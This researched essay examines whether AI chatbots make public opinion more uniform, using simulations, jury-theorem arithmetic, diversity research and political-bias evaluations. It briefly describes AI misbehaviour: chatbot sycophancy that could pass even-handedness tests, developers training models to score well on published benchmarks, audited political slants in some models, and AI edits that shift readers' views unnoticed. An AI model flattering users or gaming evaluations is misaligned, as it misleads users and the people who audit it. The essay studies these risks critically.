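This might mean that models help people converge, but the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and results for the Grok-only networks varied enough between runs that 0.20 could easily be due to chance. Participants were also guessing what a group would accept, not giving their own opinions. This distinction mattered for Grok, whose networks ended at 0.57 when the researchers told the models to express their own views.

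Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated far more discussions (50,000), but LLMs played the people as well as the chatbots. A chatbot instructed to be neutral shifted opinions more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, by 0.123 points compared with 0.069 on a five-point scale. This is plausible because like-minded groups hear few other views. In the simulation, giving a chatbot the user's profile also greatly increased its influence when it took a side, but in the large British experiments on persuasion, personal information made very little difference to how much chatbots persuaded real people. Simulations like this one can suggest what to test, but they are a poor substitute for experiments with real people.

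### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The two-community example makes it possible to change one assumption at a time. In each row of this table, the communities start at 0.3 and 0.7:

| Version of the model | Shift in average opinion | Share of the gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0 | 81% |
| One AI with a neutral point of 0.7 edits every post | 0.064 | 60% |
| Stubbornness is 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.024 | 84% (94% without AI) |
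| The AI edits one post in five, evenly across the network | 0.017 | 76% |
| Readers discount half of the AI's pull | 0.038 | 69% |
| Two AIs, with neutral points of 0.3 and 0.7, are equally popular in both communities | 0 | 60% |
| Each community uses the AI closer to its own view | 0 | 86% |

Stubbornness makes a large difference, but nobody has measured it in chatbot users, and it may also change during a discussion. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated people who became less stubborn as their neighbors' views diverged from their own, and who used AI less as their opinions grew stronger. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved less when stubbornness was more flexible, and more when people with strong opinions cut back on AI. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the simple formula, which is therefore unreliable when people's habits depend on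 their opinions.

When the AI edits only a fifth of posts, the average still moves more than a quarter as much as when it edits all of them. The larger uncertainty is how much people adjust their views after reading a slightly altered post. The field experiment on stealth persuasion found very small effects, which suggests that people may give such posts much less weight than they do in the example.

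The model also cannot represent backlash, because it allows influence to be weak but never negative. If skeptics of Proposition 40 suspected that an AI was making everyone sound enthusiastic, they might discount the posts or move the other way. People resisted a chatbot more after reading that it was biased against their party, but readers of edited posts would first have to notice the editing.

Rival models could help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for models that learn from AI-generated text. But if both communities use two models with opposite slants equally, this protects only the average opinion, and the gap between their views narrows as much as it would with one AI. If each community chooses the AI closer to its own view, the gap is slightly wider than it would be without any AI. The models that edited posts mostly had similar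 biases, but on abortion, Gemma's edits and Grok's explanations already lean in opposite directions.

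## When does agreement make a society's judgment worse?

When two communities move closer together on Proposition 40, whether that matters depends partly on how they came to agree. A crowd can be more accurate than its members because their separate errors partly cancel out, but this doesn't happen with errors they copy from the same source.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic version of this idea in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

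If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a factual question, such as whether the tax would raise more than $70 billion, then on average about 61 of them get it right. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which happens about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 40 of the voters adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The average voter improves from 60% to 72%, but the majority is now right only about 90% of the time, because the chatbot's answer almost always wins. When the chatbot is right, its 40 followers need just 11 of the other 61 voters to be right too, which is almost certain. When it is wrong, 51 of those 61 must be right to outvote its followers. Usually only about 37 are, and the chance of 51 or more is less than one in 10,000.

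| Voters who copy the chatbot | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 40 | 72% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

A few voters who copy the chatbot help slightly, because they add accurate votes without deciding the outcome. In an electorate of millions, the other voters almost always outvote the chatbot's mistakes if fewer than a sixth of voters copy it, but almost never do if more than a sixth copy it. This threshold is lower when the other voters are less accurate. If they were right only 52% of the time, it would be about 4%, which is less than the 8% of American adults who were asking chatbots about the 2026 election.

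The same applies to estimates. Suppose 100 people guess the tax's revenue, each with a typical error of $20 billion, and they are as likely to guess too high as too low. If their errors are independent, the average guess is typically off by $2 billion. Now suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to the answer of a chatbot whose typical error is also $20 billion. Each person's typical error falls to about $16.5 billion, but the error of the average guess rises to about $4.3 billion, because every guess now includes a fifth of the chatbot's error.

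Voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. In such cases, adding more jurors doesn't bring the verdict ever closer to certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem in which even an enormous group is only about as reliable as the evidence its members share. A million people who agree because they read the same answer therefore provide little more evidence than the answer itself.

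### When copying helps

Copying a more accurate source is a good strategy for a small group. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If two of them instead copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority is correct 86% of the time. Without copying, it takes about 41 such voters for the majority to be as accurate as the chatbot.

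Copying also helps if the source is more reliable than the crowd. If 40 of the 101 voters copied a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, the majority's accuracy would rise from 98% to 99%.

Real electorates probably have more to gain from chatbots than this example suggests, because their members' errors were never independent. Voters follow parties, campaigns and news channels. If the 40 voters had previously copied a television host who was right 70% of the time, the majority would also have been right 70% of the time, and switching to the chatbot would raise that to 90%. The 98% figure overstates how good voters' judgment was before chatbots, so the fair comparison is with the sources that chatbots replace.

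Competition between sources can also restore much of the accuracy lost to copying. If 20 voters copy one chatbot and 20 copy another, and each chatbot is right 90% of the time, the majority is again right about 98% of the time. This works only if the chatbots make different mistakes, which is less likely because rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

### Agreeing too early

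The jury theorem treats the evidence as fixed, but people's beliefs can determine which evidence they collect next. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from one another's experimental results. For example, they might be comparing an established treatment with a new one that is actually better. If the first trials of the new treatment go badly by chance and everyone hears about it, everyone may go back to the old treatment, and nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Scientists who haven't heard about those results keep testing the new treatment. Under some conditions, communities whose members knew less about each other's results were therefore more likely to reach the right conclusion, though they took longer.

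In a 2010 paper, Zollman used stomach ulcers as a historical example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Zollman's ideal is "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for theories to get a fair test and then ends. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman on two ways to achieve it, limiting information and giving people extreme initial beliefs. Either can help, but using both makes disagreement "too stable".

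However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that the benefit of limiting communication disappears under many other settings of the model, and concludes that cutting scientists off from each other is generally bad advice. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2023) adds that whatever preserves diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work. The broader idea that temporary diversity helps groups solve problems has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help teams, from individual inertia to noisy communication, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

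A chatbot that gives everyone the same summary of the evidence resembles Zollman's fully connected community. This does little harm when public opinion doesn't affect what anyone tries. But if every state rejected a wealth tax because of the same early estimate of how many billionaires would leave, nobody would find out whether the estimate was right.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) makes the bolder claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Their simulation arranged 2,000 random values in a circle and had simple programs search for the highest one. Each program was a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It checked the values that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none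 of its steps led to one. In a group, each program continued from where the last one had stopped.

Ten programs chosen at random from all 6,840 found higher values than the ten that had done best alone. Page's explanation is that the best problem solvers tend to think alike, so adding more of them contributes little (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, 2004).

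Hong and Page also presented a mathematical theorem, which Thompson calls trivial in the 2014 critique *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* The theorem assumes that any one program sometimes fails, that all the programs together always succeed, and that several copies of a program do no better than one. It follows almost immediately that the full set beats any number of copies of the best program. The assumption about copies doesn't fit people, because ten people painting a house divide up the walls, while ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. To rule it out, the theorem needs the extra condition that no two solutions have the same value.

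Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its cause. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the programs' lists position by position and counting the differences. By that measure, one random group scored 131 out of a possible 135, and the ten best programs scored 120. If diversity explained the random group's success, groups that scored 135 should have done better, but they did worse than the typical random group. Thompson concludes that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness.

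That is a strong objection to the measure, but a weaker one to the idea behind it. The measure treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. In the two groups that Thompson lists, the ten best programs use only 10 different step lengths between them, while the random group uses 19 of the possible 20. More step lengths mean more ways out of a dead end, which is close to what Page meant.

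Applying the result to people is a larger problem. In *Diversität und Demokratie*, Berger, Singer and colleagues argue that the best programs aren't experts, so their loss to diverse groups is no argument against government by experts. The values are random, so a program's success on one circle doesn't help it on the next. In simulations with smoother patterns, where skill means more, groups of the best performers win, although diverse groups can regain the advantage when there are more search methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

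Research on actual groups supports a more modest conclusion. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. A varied crowd might do well at guessing how many billionaires would leave California over a tax, but a lawyer would be better at judging whether the tax would survive in court.

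### The case for agreement

Nobody benefits from differing beliefs about the voter registration deadline. Much of the disagreement that chatbots might reduce comes from mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. On most factual questions, non-experts do better to adopt the view of experts than to work out the answer alone. If chatbots pass on expert opinion, as the "technocratising" thesis predicts, the public should be right more often.

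In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended dissent on the grounds that an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of the truth. Even if it is false, he argued, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. But he also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought that human well-being could almost be measured by that number.

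But experts can be wrong together, as when most of them rejected the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. They read the same journals and work from the same data, so the number who agree can make the evidence look stronger than it is. This doesn't mean dissenters are usually right, since people remember the ulcer theory and forget the many theories that were rightly rejected. The argument for keeping minority views available is that some will eventually prove correct and nobody can reliably predict which.

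Expertise also has limits that better evidence can't remove. The jury theorem applies only if one answer is correct independently of the vote, and philosophers disagree about whether moral and political questions have such answers. An economist may know more than other voters about how much Proposition 40 would raise. The economist can also clarify the consequences of taxing accumulated wealth, but has no special authority over how much each consequence should count in deciding whether a state should do it. If people adopt a chatbot's leaning on whether to tax wealth because it is knowledgeable about revenue, their views become more alike without becoming more accurate in any way a researcher could check.

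Mill also argued that students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, because teachers tend to restate those arguments in their own terms. A chatbot's balanced summary doesn't meet this standard, since it is more like the teacher's account. It is still better than nothing, which is what many voters would otherwise get on an obscure ballot measure.

### Which diversity?

Diversity can narrow in one respect and not in others. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* argues that researchers who confuse different concepts of diversity draw unjustified conclusions. For chatbots and public opinion, it helps to separate four things that vary between people:

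| What varies | Example | What a society loses if it narrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts believed | How much the tax would raise | Little if the shared belief is true, but a chance of correction if it is false |
| Values held | Whether a state should tax accumulated wealth | A voice for some people's priorities, even if everyone has the facts right |
| Arguments known | Private companies are hard to value | Reasons that could change minds or improve the policy |
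| Styles of expression | The wording of a letter to a newspaper | Clues to who is writing, but not necessarily any opinion |

Losing arguments is the hardest of these losses to defend, since a person can know an argument and still reject it. Losing styles is the easiest to measure, and much of the evidence in the best-known recent survey is about style. In that survey, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that LLMs are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it as an opinion piece, although they had called their 2025 preprint a review.

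Their most direct evidence is on language. When LLMs polish Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and the author's age, personality or political affiliation becomes harder to infer. The preprint also reports that Indian participants who wrote with an LLM about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans.

Most of the evidence on perspectives concerns the models. For example, researchers had GPT-3.5 answer questionnaires about values 1,000 times and found much less variation than among people from different cultures. This doesn't show how such answers affect the people who read them. The main experiment cited on users' own opinions, the 2023 study of slanted writing assistants, didn't test whether those opinions became more alike.

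Sourati and colleagues describe experiments in which people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more similar from person to person. This is closer to a loss of arguments. If it also happened in politics, letters about Proposition 40 might all raise the same two objections. But the finding may not carry over, because creative tasks reward novelty and someone who writes down a chatbot's idea doesn't necessarily believe it.

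The article also cites Hong and Page to claim that groups who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able, but their simulation can't support a claim that strong. The article does acknowledge that diversity has drawbacks. Varied groups find it harder to coordinate, and a standard language can protect speakers of minority dialects from prejudice. It also notes that nobody has followed people's reasoning over years of using LLMs, which is the evidence that would be needed to support its main warning.

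### Organized publics

In all these arguments, a society's judgment is better the more often it gets the right answer. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this standard leaves out what keeps a democracy working. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation among randomly chosen citizens and too little on parties, movements and civic associations, whose members have interests to defend and expect to deal with each other again. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they expect further chances to bargain and win.

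Following the philosopher John Dewey, Farrell and Han describe a public as people who share a problem, recognize it and act on it together. Their main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centers, child-care providers and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many Muslim, rural and barbershop members supported the ruling. ISAIAH's leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and they kept the coalition together. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

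The members of ISAIAH still disagreed about abortion, so a survey would have found their opinions as far apart as before. They also didn't set their interests aside, as people are supposed to do when they deliberate as disinterested citizens. By this account, the spread of opinion matters less than whether people who disagree have reasons to keep working together.

The other successful case is a decade-long negotiation over how to allocate donated kidneys. Two cases can't establish how often such groups succeed. Farrell and Han acknowledge that organized groups can also damage democracy, as civic associations did when they helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. They don't claim to know how chatbots will affect such groups. LLMs might draw people towards mainstream beliefs, though nothing in the training guarantees those beliefs are right. A tool like the Habermas Machine might help a coalition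 find common ground. Campaigns might also use AI to send each type of voter a separate message, which could win an election but leave the winners with little loyalty to one another.

A chatbot could also weaken a public without changing anyone's opinion. If union members settled their doubts about Proposition 40 with ChatGPT instead of at a meeting, they might learn more about the tax but lose practice in bargaining with each other. None of the experiments on chatbots and opinion measured this effect.

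## What could protect diversity of opinion, and at what cost?

A good remedy for homogenization would keep arguments and values from disappearing without protecting factual mistakes. Literacy lessons can weaken a chatbot's influence, but they leave its answers unchanged. Retrieval makes answers more varied but can bring in unreliable sources. Other remedies change how chatbots answer, how many models people use, or what rules companies must follow.

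### Even-handed answers

Developers have mostly tried to make chatbots treat both sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, covering 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay supporting Proposition 40, and the other for an essay opposing it. Another LLM judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments and whether the chatbot refused either request.

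In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The comparison with GPT-5 may be unfair, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt (instructions that precede every conversation), which asks for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 without one. But Gemini also ran without a system prompt, and it scored highest.

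The grader in the 2025 test was itself a Claude model. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness ratings 92% of the time, while in a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85%. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

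A sycophantic chatbot could get a perfect even-handedness score on this test by writing an equally strong one-sided essay for whoever asked. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Each test conversation also has only one request and one answer, so the test can't detect a model that gives way when a user argues back.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) judges each answer against a written standard instead of comparing two answers. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it (so political sycophancy counts as bias), presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing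 without a good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and emotionally charged liberal questions led to the most biased answers.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users, including recipes and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If 1% of those answers were about politics, nearly 1% of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still hold. In the Washington Post's audit, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The audit tested a newer model on deliberately political questions, but the gap is so wide that the two tests probably define bias differently.

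### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a published description of how it should behave. Under this document, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms and not volunteer political opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives.

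According to the constitution, Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to favor approaches that don't lead to "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". Neither company's bias test measures homogenization.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The value closest to Anthropic's concern is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot could meet that goal for each user while public opinion as a whole became more uniform.

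An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec encouraged the model to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One addition explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. This could make answers more useful, but memory is also one way ChatGPT can learn a user's politics and adapt to them.

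### Where balance falls short

A chatbot that gave every voter the same three arguments for Proposition 40 and the same three against it could do well on both companies' tests. But its answers would narrow the spread of opinion, as any uniform answer would. If the six arguments were equally common, the Hill-Shannon diversity of its answers would be 6, no matter how many people asked.

Balance can also mislead when the evidence is one-sided. Someone who asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election shouldn't get two equally strong cases. Anthropic's test checks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, so an honest model could lose points if paired prompts requested research supporting each side of a question that research has largely settled. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. This avoids the problem, but someone has to decide which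 viewpoints are legitimate.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argued that presenting "both sides" isn't enough and that an AI should learn to distinguish facts from values. For Proposition 40, a chatbot could explain why the revenue estimates differed, say which assumptions seemed better supported, and let voters decide whether to tax wealth. The drawback is that voters would then depend on the chatbot's judgment about the assumptions.

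### Showing several reasonable positions

Pluralistic alignment means designing models whose answers reflect a range of human values instead of a single compromise. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of it, taken from a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues. The last column gives the simple model's results for a weight of 0.2 and an initial SD of 2.

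| Form | What the user gets | New SD of opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | The range of reasonable answers | 1.6 to 1.97 |
| Steerable | An answer from a chosen viewpoint | 2.0 if users choose their own |
| Distributional | An answer drawn at random, with each view as common as it is among the public | 1.65 |

The result for the Overton form depends on which position readers move towards. Suppose the chatbot presents positions at 2, 5 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 10. The SD falls to 1.6 if everyone moves towards the midpoint, but only to 1.97 if everyone moves towards the position closest to their own.

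The distributional form produces the most varied answers but, like any random assignment, does little to preserve the spread of opinion. It would also repeat popular mistakes as often as the public makes them. Steerable models preserve the spread best, but they let people hear only their own side. The Overton form requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it gives users more to read.

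Ordinary training seems to work against all three. Sorensen and colleagues found that after training on human preferences, models' answers had about half as much entropy (a measure of variety) as before and were further from the distribution of human views. Asking a model to play different people may not restore the variety. In a 2026 study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, Shi and Haupt had LLMs simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers agreed on subjects where the real ones disagree.

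One technical solution, called modular pluralism, has a main model query several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The main model can summarize their answers, pick the most relevant one or combine their probabilities. Researchers published at least four other systems for producing pluralistic answers in 2025 and 2026. According to Ghosh and colleagues, most such work relies on automated scores or expert ratings rather than the experience of users. So these systems can produce more varied text, but whether this leads readers to think more independently is largely untested.

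### Many different models

Another approach is to have more models that differ from each other. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether this slows the decline that occurs when models train on AI-written text. They started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training on its share, each model wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it among the models as training text for the next round, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds.

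The measure of performance was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. A group of 16 models, each with a sixteenth of the data, started out worse but improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four did best in both model families tested.

With larger models, the best number of models to use rose to 16, the most the researchers tried, so the optimum may be higher. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed how many models worked best.

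This is evidence that a variety of models can preserve knowledge that a single model would lose, but it is much weaker evidence about opinions. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 355 million parameters. They differed only because each was trained on a random portion of the same encyclopedia, so nothing made one more conservative or more skeptical than another.

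Hodel and West suggest that governments monitor how similar models are, subsidize specialized ones that serve minority communities, and perhaps limit the dominance of any single model. In their first round, however, dividing the data made every model worse. Users sorting themselves by politics could also keep communities further apart. Brookings opposes building conservative-leaning chatbots to offset the liberal ones, arguing that this would further polarize the public.

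### Several voices on one screen

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the chat window is part of the problem because it presents one confident voice and an apparently finished answer. They propose showing several characters at once, and in their mockup a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond side by side. The user can change how many characters there are and how much they differ. The idea comes partly from multiplayer games, in which each role sees only part of the situation. Games in which one player controls a group of characters typically have three to five active voices, which suggests a limit on how many a user can follow.

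Nobody has yet shown that this design protects diversity of opinion. Ghosh and colleagues' paper is a literature review and a call for research, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots with a single voice. In one study of 94 university students, for example, those whose chatbot asked probing questions scored higher on reflective thinking. A 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues is closer to the proposal. Groups of AI agents discussed subjects such as self-driving cars with users and changed their opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people.

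That result could count against the proposal. People who hear four voices may take them for four independent sources when one model wrote them all, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a one-sided group can increase the pressure to conform. If the characters differ only in tone, users get the same claims four times. Even a well-designed version takes longer to read, and users don't need a Skeptic's opinion on simple facts such as a registration deadline. A design by Ye and colleagues might work better. It requires users to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments, which at least makes them think of their own reasons first.

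### Public rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that offers the same model to the public has a reason to apply the government's standards to both. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its neutrality test as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". But in Brookings' tests that year, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right.

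The main objection is that a government can impose its own views in the name of neutrality. According to Brookings, the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains is itself contested. A later administration could use the same power to label different ideas as bias. A single standard for all developers, whichever party wrote it, would also tend to make their chatbots' answers more alike.

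The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. It classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot with a slight default lean probably falls into neither category, since nobody designed it to sway an election. The Act also requires that people know they are talking to an AI, but a label saying so did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment on transparency notices.

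The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to the spread of opinion. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to civic discourse and elections, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to Google Search and presumably to its AI summaries, but to a standalone chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

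### Audits and usage data

Without such rules, companies decide for themselves what counts as balanced. The audit of Grok's explanations found that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can increase its bias. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the concern that Claude's loyalty to Anthropic could conflict with its commitment to being trustworthy, for instance when a researcher is investigating the company.

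Outside audits would make this power easier to check. Brookings found no shared industry benchmark for political bias and criticized OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as not transparent enough. Anthropic has published its test requests and its instructions to the grader, while OpenAI, according to Brookings, has provided no way to reproduce its results. But publishing a test also lets developers train their models to do well on it.

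In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude 5.5 models had scored 99% for even-handedness. In *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot said it could not find how many prompt pairs were behind that result or which grader had scored them. The site ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models, and a grader from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This result is encouraging but imprecise, since even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%. In April, Anthropic was working with three outside organizations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

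Audits that put prepared questions to a chatbot can't measure its effect on the diversity of opinion, because that effect depends on which people get which answers. Anthropic has published the share of conversations that concern elections, but researchers would also need to know how closely the answers match users' existing views. Political conversations are sensitive, so giving outsiders direct access to them would put users' privacy at risk.

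Volunteers could tell researchers their views on an issue and share the answers chatbots give them, much as volunteers have let researchers record their Google results. With 1,000 volunteers, researchers could estimate the correlation between views and answers to within about 0.06, although volunteers may not be typical users. A chatbot company could calculate a similar figure from its own records without releasing anyone's conversations, but it would have to infer users' views from their messages, and the public would have to trust the result.
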